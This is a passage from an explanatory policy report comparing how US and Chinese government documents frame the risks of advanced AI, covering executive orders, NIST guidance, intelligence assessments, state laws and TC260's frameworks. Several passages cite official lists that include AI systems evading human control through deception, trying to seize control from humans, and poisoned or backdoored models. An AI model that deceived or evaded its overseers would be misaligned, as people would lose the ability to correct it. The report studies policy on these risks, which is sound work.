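# How the US and Chinese governments frame the risks of advanced AI

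## Who speaks for each government on AI risk, and in what kind of document?

The United States and China are home to most of the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Both governments say publicly that such systems can be dangerous, but they prioritize different dangers. According to a common summary, Chinese officials fear leaks of state secrets, false information, and breaches of company data, while American officials fear misuse of AI, economic disruption, interference in democracy, and autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated.

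Readers can check that claim about the two governments' views against what the governments have written, and there are competing accounts. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) contrasts Silicon Valley's dread of a system nobody can stop with the idea that Beijing might just shut the system down, cut off the internet and detain whoever was responsible. Easy Mandarin News' *How China and the West View AI Risks* (2026), a simplified news item for language learners, says China's national security authorities put political security first and also list cyberattacks and leaks of confidential information as risks, while some Western technology experts worry more that humans will become unable to manage the technology. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* takes nearly the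 opposite view, finding four concerns that both sides share: escalation through cyberattacks, help with biological and chemical weapons, mass persuasion, and systems that their operators cannot reliably control.

The newspaper and the language-learning site both compare the Chinese state with Western technologists, who do not speak for the US government. It therefore helps to know who speaks for each government, and in what kind of document, before comparing their fears.

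### Framing and securitisation

Framing a risk means choosing what counts as a danger, who poses it, whom it threatens and who should deal with it. The idea comes from communication research. In Robert Entman's standard definition, reproduced in Willamette University's *Selection and Salience (Entman)*, to frame something is to select certain aspects of it and make them prominent, and so promote a particular view of what the problem is, what caused it, how to judge it morally and what to do about it.

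Officials can frame the same incident as different kinds of risk. Suppose a popular chatbot wrongly tells thousands of users that a large bank has stopped paying out deposits, and queues form outside the branches. One official calls this a product fault that harmed the bank and its customers, and says the developer should test its product better and pay for the damage. A colleague calls it a threat to public order because the rumour and the crowd endanger social stability, and wants the regulator to make the company filter what its model tells people about banks. Someone else suspects that a foreign intelligence service planted false stories where the model would learn from them, which would make the nation the victim and the matter one for the security services.

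The chatbot's sentence is the same throughout and doesn't show which description is right, and even an honest investigator might not be able to tell. Tsinghua CISS, the international security centre of Tsinghua University in Beijing, has published a warning that governments may increasingly see system failures as hostile intent as AI becomes more autonomous and opaque.

Securitisation means presenting an issue as a threat grave enough to justify exceptional measures. An official securitises a bank rumour, for example, by moving it from the consumer-protection desk to the security services. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, take the concept from a 1998 book by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, which treats security as a status that people construct, not an objective condition. An issue acquires that status when someone *successfully* frames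 it as an existential threat. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) describes three stages. A non-political issue interests almost nobody in politics. When it becomes political, it gets public debate, decisions and money under the ordinary rules. When it is securitised, those rules no longer apply. The theory is about how people handle a threat, real or not, so calling an issue securitised doesn't imply that the threat is imaginary.

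The exceptional measure can be less regulation rather than a crackdown. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that American policymakers who equate leadership in AI with national security create a nearly irresistible case against meaningful regulation. Its evidence includes a submission to the federal government in which OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". OpenAI used securitisation as a reason for the state to leave developers alone, whereas in the bank example it brings in the spies.

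### One Chinese word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", so a Chinese official can use it without specifying which is meant. In English-language AI policy, "safety" usually refers to accidents and unforeseen behaviour, and "security" to deliberate attack or abuse.

The English wording attributed to the Chinese government can depend on the translator. In 2025 China issued a national standard for generative AI services, such as chatbots, with its own English title, "Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service". The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, changed "security" to "safety" in its translation. A note in CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) explains that the standard mainly covers preventing accidents and unforeseen problems, with less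 on deliberate abuse or sabotage. The change is defensible, but a count of how often each government writes "safety" will differ depending on which version the researcher uses.

Neither "safety" nor "security" fits *anquan* well. The standard has an appendix of 31 risks, and according to China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), the list starts with violations of "core socialist values", which include undermining national unity. Few American engineers would call that AI safety, and it is hardly computer security either. The same ambiguity appears throughout official publications. On the cover of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), *anquan* is "Safety" in the title and part of "Cybersecurity" in the issuing committee's name. Guo and Zhang, who mapped the words that occur near each other in official texts, kept *anquan* as one combined term instead of choosing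 between the two.

### Six kinds of document, by weight

Binding law carries the most weight because companies can be penalized for ignoring it. In the United States, it comes from Congress and the state legislatures. A presidential executive order is weaker because it binds federal agencies and the next president can revoke it, as Donald Trump did in January 2025 with Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI. China's main binding text on chatbots is the 2023 Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which provides for a security assessment in Article 17.

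Technical standards rank below law and turn its general duties into requirements that an inspector can measure. In China, a technical document of March 2024 gave companies a clear test for the assessment in Article 17, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. That document became the basis for the national standard with the two English titles, which took effect on 1 November 2025. The standard requires at least 90 percent of a sample of a model's output to be free of all 31 listed risks.

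This standard is formally a recommendation, as the "T" in its code, GB/T 45654, indicates. But companies have little choice but to follow it if China Media Project is right that nobody can legally launch a model in China without first filing it with the internet regulator and meeting the regulator's standards. CSET cautions that it is unclear how far anyone can enforce the stricter measures, because Chinese developers compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

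Voluntary guidance imposes no duty. The American example is the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Chinese one is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which appeared in 2024, 2025 and, as version 3.0, in September 2026. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) compare the second version, Framework 2.0, with NIST's guidance and expect China to turn its guidance into binding standards and rules much faster than the US. They note that within four months of the first version, the committee responsible had drafted a plan of the standards needed to carry it out, and that ten days after the second, it was recruiting organisations to help write a standard for grading risks. Wen Yuheng, a scholar of AI law in Beijing, said in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026)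 that version 3.0 is not mandatory but is a benchmark that regulators may follow.

An intelligence assessment is a judgement about who might do harm and how. It does not legally bind companies, and the public sees only the version an agency decides to release.

Leaders' speeches can carry more political weight than their legal force suggests. Chinese ministries take their direction from the Communist Party leadership, so a speech by Xi Jinping may be a better predictor of next year's rules than current guidance is. An American president's remarks also matter, but Congress, the courts and the states need not follow them.

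Diplomatic texts are the least reliable evidence of what a government fears, since each side writes them with the other in mind. After the two governments held their first talks on AI in May 2024, the American statement included concern over misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" (the People's Republic of China). According to PBS's *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China*, the Chinese Foreign Ministry said Beijing had taken a "stern stance" on American restrictions against it. Someone who read only these two texts might conclude that each government saw the other as its main AI risk.

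The agenda of such talks is also selective. The specific risks named in a 2024 Project Syndicate account of Washington's aims when it engages other countries on AI are military and national-security ones: autonomous weapons, AI-powered biological warfare, and nonstate actors obtaining advanced hardware and software. A list of American fears based on that agenda would have autonomous weapons near the top, whatever domestic agencies were working on at the time.

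### Who writes them

On the American side:

- The White House issues executive orders, strategies and fact sheets; since 2026 its preferred name for advanced AI has been "super intelligence" (SI).
- NIST, part of the Commerce Department, writes voluntary risk guidance, and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models.
- The intelligence agencies publish unclassified versions of their threat assessments.
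- The Pentagon writes directives that bind the armed forces, including on autonomous weapons.
- Congress passes federal statutes.
- The states pass their own laws, which can bind companies that do business there.

On the Chinese side:

- The Party leadership sets the direction; in April 2025 the Politburo, its top policymaking body, held what AI Safety in China, a newsletter, called its first meeting devoted to AI in seven years.
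- The State Council, China's cabinet, issues regulations and national plans; Caixin Global's *As AI Risks Rise, China and US Search for Different Guardrails* (2026) traces the policy of developing industry and safety in parallel back to the State Council in 2017.
- The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of the internet, data and AI, writes binding rules and runs the filing system for models.
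- TC260, a standards committee under the CAC, writes most AI safety standards as well as the AI Safety Governance Framework.
- The Ministry of State Security, the civilian intelligence service, puts out public warnings about spying and leaks.
- The Foreign Ministry handles diplomatic texts and rebuttals; in September 2026, as Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, recounts, it dismissed American calls for slower AI development as "fearmongering".

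Some influential people belong on neither list. The China AI Safety and Development Association gives a platform to well-connected figures, including Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, and Xue Lan, an outside adviser to the State Council (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Their views may well reach the leadership, but they are not government policy. The same is true of Chinese academics' views. *Chinese Assessments of AI* (Arcesati and Creemers) discusses an article by two scholars, Huang Rihan and Yao Haolong, who worry about mass unemployment and military uses of AI, fears that the common summary attributes to Washington. The article is only weak evidence against that summary, because Huang and Yao hold no office that would let them speak for Beijing.

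### Comparing like with like

Comparing one country's laws with the other's guidance is an easy mistake. A comparison of China's chatbot rules with NIST's framework makes Beijing look preoccupied with political speech and Washington with engineering, partly because companies must follow the Chinese rules to sell a product, while the NIST framework is advice.

Careful researchers run into a milder form of the problem. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) compares Biden's executive order with Chinese standards and reports from Chinese companies, including Tencent. It finds that the order expresses concern that federal data could help someone build dangerous capabilities, and it finds no equivalent concern in the Chinese documents. This may reflect a real difference between the governments, or it may reflect the choice of documents, since a company's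 security report is unlikely to set out policy on government data.

Even within China, binding rules and non-binding guidance give different impressions of which AI risks worry Beijing. Sheehan and Singer observe that the binding rules have been driven mainly by control over politically sensitive content, with data privacy, discrimination and labour as secondary concerns. Framework 2.0, which is non-binding, covers nearly thirty risks, including help with weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control over AI.

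Much of the disagreement over whether China "shares" Western safety concerns comes from citing different documents. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a voluntary pledge on AI safety, which Singer took as a sign of surprising agreement with Western developers on safeguards. Alex Colville of the China Media Project replied by pointing to the national standard, which lists political content first, and noted that ten of the 17 signatories had contributed to it. The standard carries more weight than the pledge because it helps decide which products may launch. But it is a standard for public chatbots, so the omission of a catastrophic risk would be weak evidence that nobody in Beijing worries about it.

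## How does the US government categorise the risks?

No US statute or agency sets out a single list of AI risks for the whole government. The White House, the intelligence agencies, a standards institute and two states have each written their own since 2023, and the federal lists changed sharply when Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden in January 2025. Biden's officials listed discrimination, job losses and disinformation alongside weapons and cyberattacks. Trump's officials began with overregulation and ideological bias, and have since put increasing emphasis on cyberattacks.

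### Two lists from the Biden years

Biden's main text on AI was Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (October 2023). Its opening paragraph warns that irresponsible use of AI could worsen "fraud, discrimination, bias, and disinformation", displace workers, stifle competition and endanger national security. This list is close to the common summary of American fears but omits autonomous weapons.

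Further down, the order has a much narrower list of dangers, in its definition of a "dual-use foundation model". A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that other products build on. To meet the definition, a model has to have at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), learn from broad data, mostly without human labelling, and be useful in many different settings. It also has to perform well, or be easy to modify so that it performs well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gives three examples of such dangerous abilities:

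- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, against a wide range of targets;
- evading human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation.

A model meets the definition even if its developer has added safeguards that try to prevent users from accessing these abilities. The definition therefore depends on what the model could do if misused, regardless of how the public version behaves.

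The order's well-known computing threshold comes from a separate rule on which models developers had to report to the government, not from this definition. It was meant to apply only until the Commerce Department wrote a better one. The rule covered any model whose training took more than 10^26 operations (single calculations, such as one multiplication). For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower.

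Owners of large computing clusters also had to report if the machines in one data centre could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would take about eleven and a half days to train a model up to the threshold of 10^26 operations. Real training runs take longer because no cluster runs at its theoretical maximum. Computing power is a crude measure of danger, but a company knows how much it will use before training starts, whereas it can only find out what the model can do by testing it afterwards.

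Biden used emergency powers for only part of the order. He told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who rented computing power to train large models that could help with cyberattacks. For those rules he relied on an existing national emergency over foreign hacking and on the president's emergency economic powers. Discrimination and harm to consumers stayed under ordinary law. In securitisation terms, the order securitised foreign access to American computing but left most of the other dangers it covered to normal politics.

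The other list is NIST's. Biden's order told the institute to add a companion on generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content) to its AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023. The result, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), subtitled *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile*, has exactly twelve numbered risks:

1. CBRN information or capabilities: easier access to knowledge or designs for such weapons.
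2. Confabulation: false statements that a model presents with confidence.
3. Dangerous, violent or hateful content, including incitement and encouragement of self-harm.
4. Data privacy: leaks or misuse of personal data, such as health or location records.
5. Environmental impacts from the computing that models need.
6. Harmful bias or homogenization: discrimination, worse performance for some groups or languages, and outputs that are too much alike.
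7. Human-AI configuration: people who rely on a system too heavily, reject it without good reason or become emotionally entangled with it.
8. Information integrity: cheaper production of misleading content, including for disinformation campaigns.
9. Information security: easier hacking, and new openings for attacks on AI systems themselves.
10. Intellectual property: unauthorised copying of protected work, and exposure of trade secrets.
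11. Obscene, degrading or abusive content, including synthetic sexual images of children.
12. Value chain and component integration: data and software from suppliers that nobody has properly checked or can trace.

NIST lists the twelve risks in alphabetical order, so the fact that weapons come first doesn't indicate its priorities. Critics of China's chatbot standard do see significance in the political content at the top of that standard's list.

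The twelve risks don't include loss of control, although Biden had included evasion of human oversight in his order nine months earlier. NIST explains that it covered only risks for which evidence already existed, and left out "speculative risks" from more advanced future systems. The order also had a different purpose from the profile. It was meant to give the government early notice of models that didn't exist yet, while the profile advises organisations on products they are using now.

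The evidence rule also affected what NIST wrote about the risks it included. On biological weapons, it cited research finding that language models gave minimal help beyond that of an ordinary search engine. That finding applied to models from 2024 and earlier, and NIST called for continued assessment because it expected the tools to improve. NIST also left job losses off the list, although a footnote mentions studies of AI's effect on labour markets.

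### Bias changes its meaning

Trump revoked Biden's order with Executive Order 14148 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179 (Federal Register, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The problems it identifies are government policies that hinder innovation, and AI systems with "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". It does not mention weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. The order makes it national policy to "sustain and enhance" American dominance in AI, and directs agencies to review everything they did under Biden's order and suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicts with that policy.

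Biden and Trump both called bias a danger, but they meant different things by it. Biden's order was concerned with unequal treatment, such as a hiring or lending system that disadvantages people who already face discrimination. In Trump's orders, bias means a political slant that someone has built into the model, perhaps while trying to prevent the unequal treatment that worried Biden.

The disagreement is clearest in a later order, number 14365 of December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), in which Trump targets state regulation. He argues that American companies are in a race with adversaries and that fifty different sets of state rules would slow them down, especially start-ups. He also objects to a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination", arguing that it may force models to produce false results. Trump therefore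 sees a law like Colorado's, which would be a safeguard on Biden's view of the risk, as one of the things that make AI dangerous. Testing a model could not settle that argument, because the two sides disagree about what an unbiased model would do.

### What the AI Action Plan counts as a risk

The administration's fullest early statement is the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), published that July under the heading "Winning the Race". The plan treats losing that race as the main danger. In the opening quotation, Trump calls holding "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. The main competitor is China, and the competition extends to diplomacy. A summary of the plan's international section on the government's *AI Action Plan* page includes countering Chinese influence in the international bodies that make rules for AI.

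Adversaries' use of American technology is a closely related concern. The same page refers to stopping adversaries from "free-riding on our innovation and investment". The remedies are stricter enforcement of export controls on the chips that train AI models, and new controls to close loopholes for chipmaking equipment. The danger here comes from who has the AI system, and it exists even if the system works perfectly.

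The US government also treats ideological bias as a procurement issue. According to CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI*, the plan would limit federal contracts to language models that are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias", and Trump signed an order requiring this on the day the plan was released. The plan also calls for NIST to remove several topics, including misinformation, from its risk framework and to examine Chinese models for alignment with the Communist Party's directives.

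Finally, the plan covers some dangers that would have been familiar to Biden's advisers. It accepts that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future", a statement that Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, welcomed as correct. These risks include cyberattacks and help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, and the plan has a separate item on biosecurity. The law firm Steptoe, in *National Security and the AI Action Plan*, took this as a sign that the administration cares about a range of AI safety issues "even if it does not use that phrase", but noted that the measures were mostly guidance, standards and voluntary evaluations.

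The US government remained concerned about dangerous capabilities in 2025. It dropped many of the other risks in Biden's order, such as discrimination and the disempowerment of workers, and categorised those that remained as national security risks.

The testing body went through the same change. NIST had set up the US AI Safety Institute under Biden, and in June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He directed it to make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluate "demonstrable risks", giving cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. CAISI was also to assess foreign models for hidden vulnerabilities and malign influence, and to guard American companies against burdensome regulation by other governments. The Action Plan then put it in charge of evaluating frontier models, the most capable ones, for national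 security risks.

The Congressional Research Service describes an "apparent shift" from AI safety, such as aligning systems with human values, to AI security, such as protection against outside attack. A Chinese official would not have needed a new word to make this shift, because *anquan* means both safety and security.

### The 2026 threat assessment

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, released their latest annual threat assessment on 18 March 2026 (*DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community*, 2026). The assessment puts the homeland first and lists its top concerns there as organised crime, drug trafficking, migration, Islamist terrorism, competition between major powers and weapons of mass destruction (U.S. Intelligence Community, 2026). AI gets about a page, in a technology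 chapter that also covers quantum computing. The headline of Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) exaggerates AI's prominence in the assessment.

Most of that page is about rivalry. The agencies describe AI as a "defining technology for the 21st century" in which American leadership brings a first-mover advantage, and they see other powers' progress as a challenge to the US economy and national security. They call China "the most capable competitor" and say it aims to displace the US as global leader by 2030, helped by a large pool of talent, extensive data, government money and growing partnerships abroad. They also say the most advanced chips come from only a few regions, which makes domestic production a priority for both countries. In *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment*, Kozlowskyj (2026) interprets this as a shift towards treating AI,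 quantum computing and chips as the main components of national power.

The assessment also includes a sentence on loss of control, which says it is essential that "humans maintain control of the machines and how AI is used". It doesn't describe how people might lose that control. The closest it comes is a passage on military and intelligence uses, such as choosing targets, designing weapons and making uncrewed vehicles more autonomous. There, the agencies say that "AI autonomy" carries risks that engineers must reduce before anyone deploys such systems widely.

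Autonomous weapons appear by name only once, in the chapter on military threats. The agencies observe that remotely operated or autonomous weapons in Ukraine have quickened the pace of the war, with both sides now adapting so fast that new measures and countermeasures follow each other within weeks. There is little evidence here that autonomous weapons were a leading American fear in 2026, although this chapter is an obvious place for such a fear to appear.

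The pages on cyberattacks do not mention AI. The pages on weapons of mass destruction warn about synthetic biology and gene editing, but not about AI models helping to make a pathogen. Defense One noted that disinformation was missing from the account of AI. The chapter on Russia lists disinformation as one of Moscow's tools but does not connect it to AI.

Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, went further than the assessment when she presented it to a House committee the next day. In *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI* (Gabbard, 2026), she said that AI would probably accelerate cyber threats, and gave the example of hackers who used an AI tool in August 2025 to extort money from governments, hospitals and religious institutions. She also spoke of machines that might "autonomously violate the interests of the American people across all domains". She said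 she was giving the agencies' assessments, not her personal views. If so, the agencies were more worried about AI than their report suggests.

### What the White House asked Congress for

Two days after the assessment came out, the White House sent Congress its recommendations for AI legislation, the *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The framework has seven headings: protecting children, safeguarding communities, intellectual property, free speech, innovation, the workforce, and a federal framework that would override state laws. Crossan, Franco and Serafino (2026), in *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, stress that the recommendations are not binding. According to DLA Piper's *White House releases the National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the White House hoped to work with Congress on matching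 legislation within a few months.

This document focuses mostly on protecting ordinary Americans in their daily lives. They include children at risk of sexual exploitation or self-harm, older people whom scammers target with AI impersonations, households whose electricity bills might rise because of a new data centre, and artists whose voice or likeness is copied. Frontier models appear in only one bullet point, under "communities", between scams and help for small businesses. It calls for Congress to ensure that national security agencies have enough technical capacity to understand such models and plan for any concerns.

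The heading on free speech concerns danger from the government itself, and is the hardest to match with anything in Chinese regulation. The White House wants Congress to stop federal agencies from pressuring AI companies to ban or alter content for partisan reasons, and to give citizens a way to seek redress if an agency tries.

The framework also advises Congress against creating a new federal AI regulator for any of these risks, and recommends relying on existing agencies and industry-led standards instead. States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety, but they "should not be permitted to regulate AI development".

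### Voluntary testing, up to a point

By June the administration was paying a good deal more attention to frontier models. Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is mainly about cyberattacks. It sets up a process for testing models before release:

1. The government develops a classified benchmark to measure how good AI models are at cyber operations.
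2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. Developers can ask whether a model they are working on would qualify.
4. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.
5. Developers and officials together choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.

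All of this is voluntary for companies, and the order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that an earlier draft provided for 90 days of early access, and that Trump put off signing for two weeks before settling on the shorter period.

Trump's definition of a covered frontier model is narrower than Biden's definition of a dual-use model. Biden's covered CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and evasion of human control, while Trump's covers only cyber capabilities. A model that was excellent at designing toxins but mediocre at hacking would apparently fall outside it. Other parts of the government can still test for biological risks, and CAISI's mandate includes them. A memorandum that Trump signed three days after the order addresses control. According to the Congressional Research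 Service, it requires the AI systems that national security agencies adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". This requirement doesn't apply to models that companies sell to other customers.

The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, said the scheme could fall short if major developers declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow, or 30 days were not long enough to find the problems. NIST's earlier testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI left out other frontier companies and did not provide for publishing results. Another worry is that a federal store of sensitive details about advanced models would be an attractive target for hackers.

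In practice, companies probably find the system less voluntary than the text of the June order suggests. The same analysis mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. By December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that a bill requiring government approval before release would in effect formalise what the administration was already doing. It also reported that the White House's SI (super intelligence) Force had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. The June order mentions neither government approval nor external auditors.

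### Three bills and two state laws

Congress had passed no general law on frontier AI by early December 2026. In September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Congress had no consensus and that the president still opposed regulation. That same week, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) counted eleven AI bills that had cleared committee but had not reached the House floor.

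Three proposals matter most for how Washington defines the risks. Republican Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced one of them, the FRONTIER Act, in July, with Democrat Lori Trahan among the cosponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes uniform national standards with requirements that grow with the size of the developer, including independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk. Trahan has since produced a revised version. It is the least prescriptive of the three, and Hashim and colleagues note that it contains no binding federal safety standards.

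Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the strictest about release, because developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for certain unintended harms from their models. It would also allow the government to require limits on how fast capabilities grow, which implies that the speed of progress is itself a danger.

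Despite their differences, all three proposals would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, have it evaluate advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. Creating a new regulator and leaving those state laws in place both go against what the White House asked for in March.

State laws already have more legal force for companies than any of these bills. Caixin Global contrasts the federal government's voluntary approach with California and New York, which require frontier developers to have safety frameworks. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Biden's order. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which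 must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state. They can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. These are nearly the same as the three dangerous abilities in the order that Trump revoked. They now have more force than they did under Biden, because no president can repeal a Californian statute.

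New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar. It requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents within 72 hours. If Congress accepted the White House's proposal to stop states from regulating AI development, both laws would be at risk of being overridden.

The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Main risks | Document | Date | Legal force | Still in effect? |
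|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, evasion of human control; also discrimination, disinformation, job losses | Executive Order 14110 | October 2023 | Bound federal agencies; reporting duties for developers | No; Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 |
| Twelve risks of generative AI | NIST generative AI profile | July 2024 | Voluntary guidance | Still available; the Action Plan calls for changes to the framework behind it |
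| Barriers to innovation, ideological bias | Executive Order 14179 | January 2025 | Binds federal agencies | Yes |
| Falling behind China, adversaries' use of US technology, ideological bias, cyber and biological threats | AI Action Plan | July 2025 | Policy plan for agencies; no direct duties for companies | Yes |
| Catastrophic harm from weapons, autonomous crime or loss of control | California's SB 53 | September 2025 | Binding on frontier developers | Yes, since 1 January 2026 |
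| Conflicting state rules, ideological bias | Executive Order 14365 | December 2025 | Binds federal agencies; cannot repeal state laws | Yes |
| Serious harm from frontier models | New York's RAISE Act | December 2025 | Binding on large developers | Enacted; applies from 1 January 2027 |
| Chinese competition, loss of human control | Annual Threat Assessment | March 2026 | None; an intelligence judgement | Latest annual edition |
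| Harm to children, scams, censorship, conflicting state rules | White House legislative framework | March 2026 | None; recommendations to Congress | Still a proposal |
| Cyberattacks using advanced AI | Executive Order 14409 | June 2026 | Binds federal agencies; voluntary for developers | Yes |
| Dangerous frontier models | FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI bills | July to December 2026 | None unless Congress passes them | Not law |

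## How does the Chinese government categorise the risks?

China has two lists that come closer to an official list of AI risks than anything the United States has. TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework covers a broad range of dangers. The national standard for generative AI services is much narrower, listing 31 risks in a model's training data and output. Companies test for these risks before they offer a chatbot to the public.

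### The map of 2024

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), which has an official English text, sorts 26 risks into two classes of thirteen. Inherent risks come from flaws in the technology, and application risks come from how people use it.

Six of the inherent risks concern models and algorithms, including opaque reasoning, bias, made-up facts and inputs designed to mislead the model. Four concern data, including collection without consent, "poisoned" training material and leaks. The other three concern the systems around the model: backdoors in development tools, attacks on computing infrastructure, and supply chain risks.

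An American engineer would recognise nearly all of these. The exception is the supply chain entry, where TC260 warns that "certain countries" may use export restrictions and other "unilateral coercive measures" to cut off chips, software and tools. TC260 names no country, but it almost certainly means the United States. Trump's Action Plan treats stricter controls on chip exports as protection against a danger, while TC260 lists such controls as a danger to AI safety.

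The application risks fall into four domains:

- **Cyberspace:** false or illegal content; fakes that deceive people or get past face recognition; staff who type internal data into a chatbot; automated hacking; and security flaws that pass from a foundation model into the products built on it.
- **Real world:** errors and breakdowns in fields such as finance, energy, transport and medicine; help with ordinary crime; and help with weapons of mass destruction or cyber weapons.
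- **Cognitive:** "information cocoons", in which personalised services narrow what people see, and "cognitive warfare", which includes fake news and meddling in other countries' affairs.
- **Ethical:** worse discrimination and a wider gap between regions; upheaval in the traditional social order; and AI that humans can no longer control.

The entry on weapons refers to non-experts who could "design, synthesize, acquire, and use" them, and to the automatic discovery of software flaws across a wide range of targets. Biden's executive order of the previous October uses almost the same wording to define a dual-use model, so TC260's drafters had probably read it.

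The AI Safety Governance Framework lists loss of control last, under ethics. Its table of risks and technical remedies pairs loss of control with emergency management for AI in key sectors such as government and critical infrastructure. That remedy seems modest for a danger the framework describes as AI "attempting to seize control from humans".

The framework is also meant to promote growth. One of its opening principles is to prioritise the innovative development of AI, and innovation is still the first priority in the 2026 edition.

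### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Framework 2.0, published on 15 September 2025, added a third class of risk. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* calls these derivative risks and describes them as the wider effects of large-scale adoption on society and the environment. They can arise even if every product works as its maker intended. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) lists examples including a fall in demand for traditional labour, disorderly construction of data centres that uses up electricity, land and water, and emotional dependence on human-like chatbots.

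Some of the changes in version 2.0 regrouped risks that version 1.0 already covered. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* says that version 1.0 also had a class of derivative risks. The official text has no such class, but the mistake is understandable because it already listed upheaval in the social order and a self-aware AI under ethics. The treatment of job losses is more clearly new. Version 1.0, from 2024, referred only vaguely to changing views on employment, while version 2.0, from 2025, directly discusses the declining value of labour. NIST left job losses out of its twelve risks, which counts against the common summary that economic disruption is an American fear.

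TC260's Framework 2.0 also dealt more fully with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Chinese developers had been releasing many of them, with the government's general support. Sheehan and Singer call the framework's discussion of the risks the first authoritative one in China. It warned that a defect in a popular base model could spread to everything built on it, and that criminals could more easily train malicious models. It proposed little beyond better assessment of how flaws spread, which Sheehan and Singer found unsatisfying.

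Control over AI also became more prominent, as one of the governing principles with a supporting appendix on trustworthy AI. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, wrote in a commentary on the CAC's website that the core aim had shifted from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control. The emphasis did change, but Wang somewhat overstates the shift, since the document lists nearly thirty risks.

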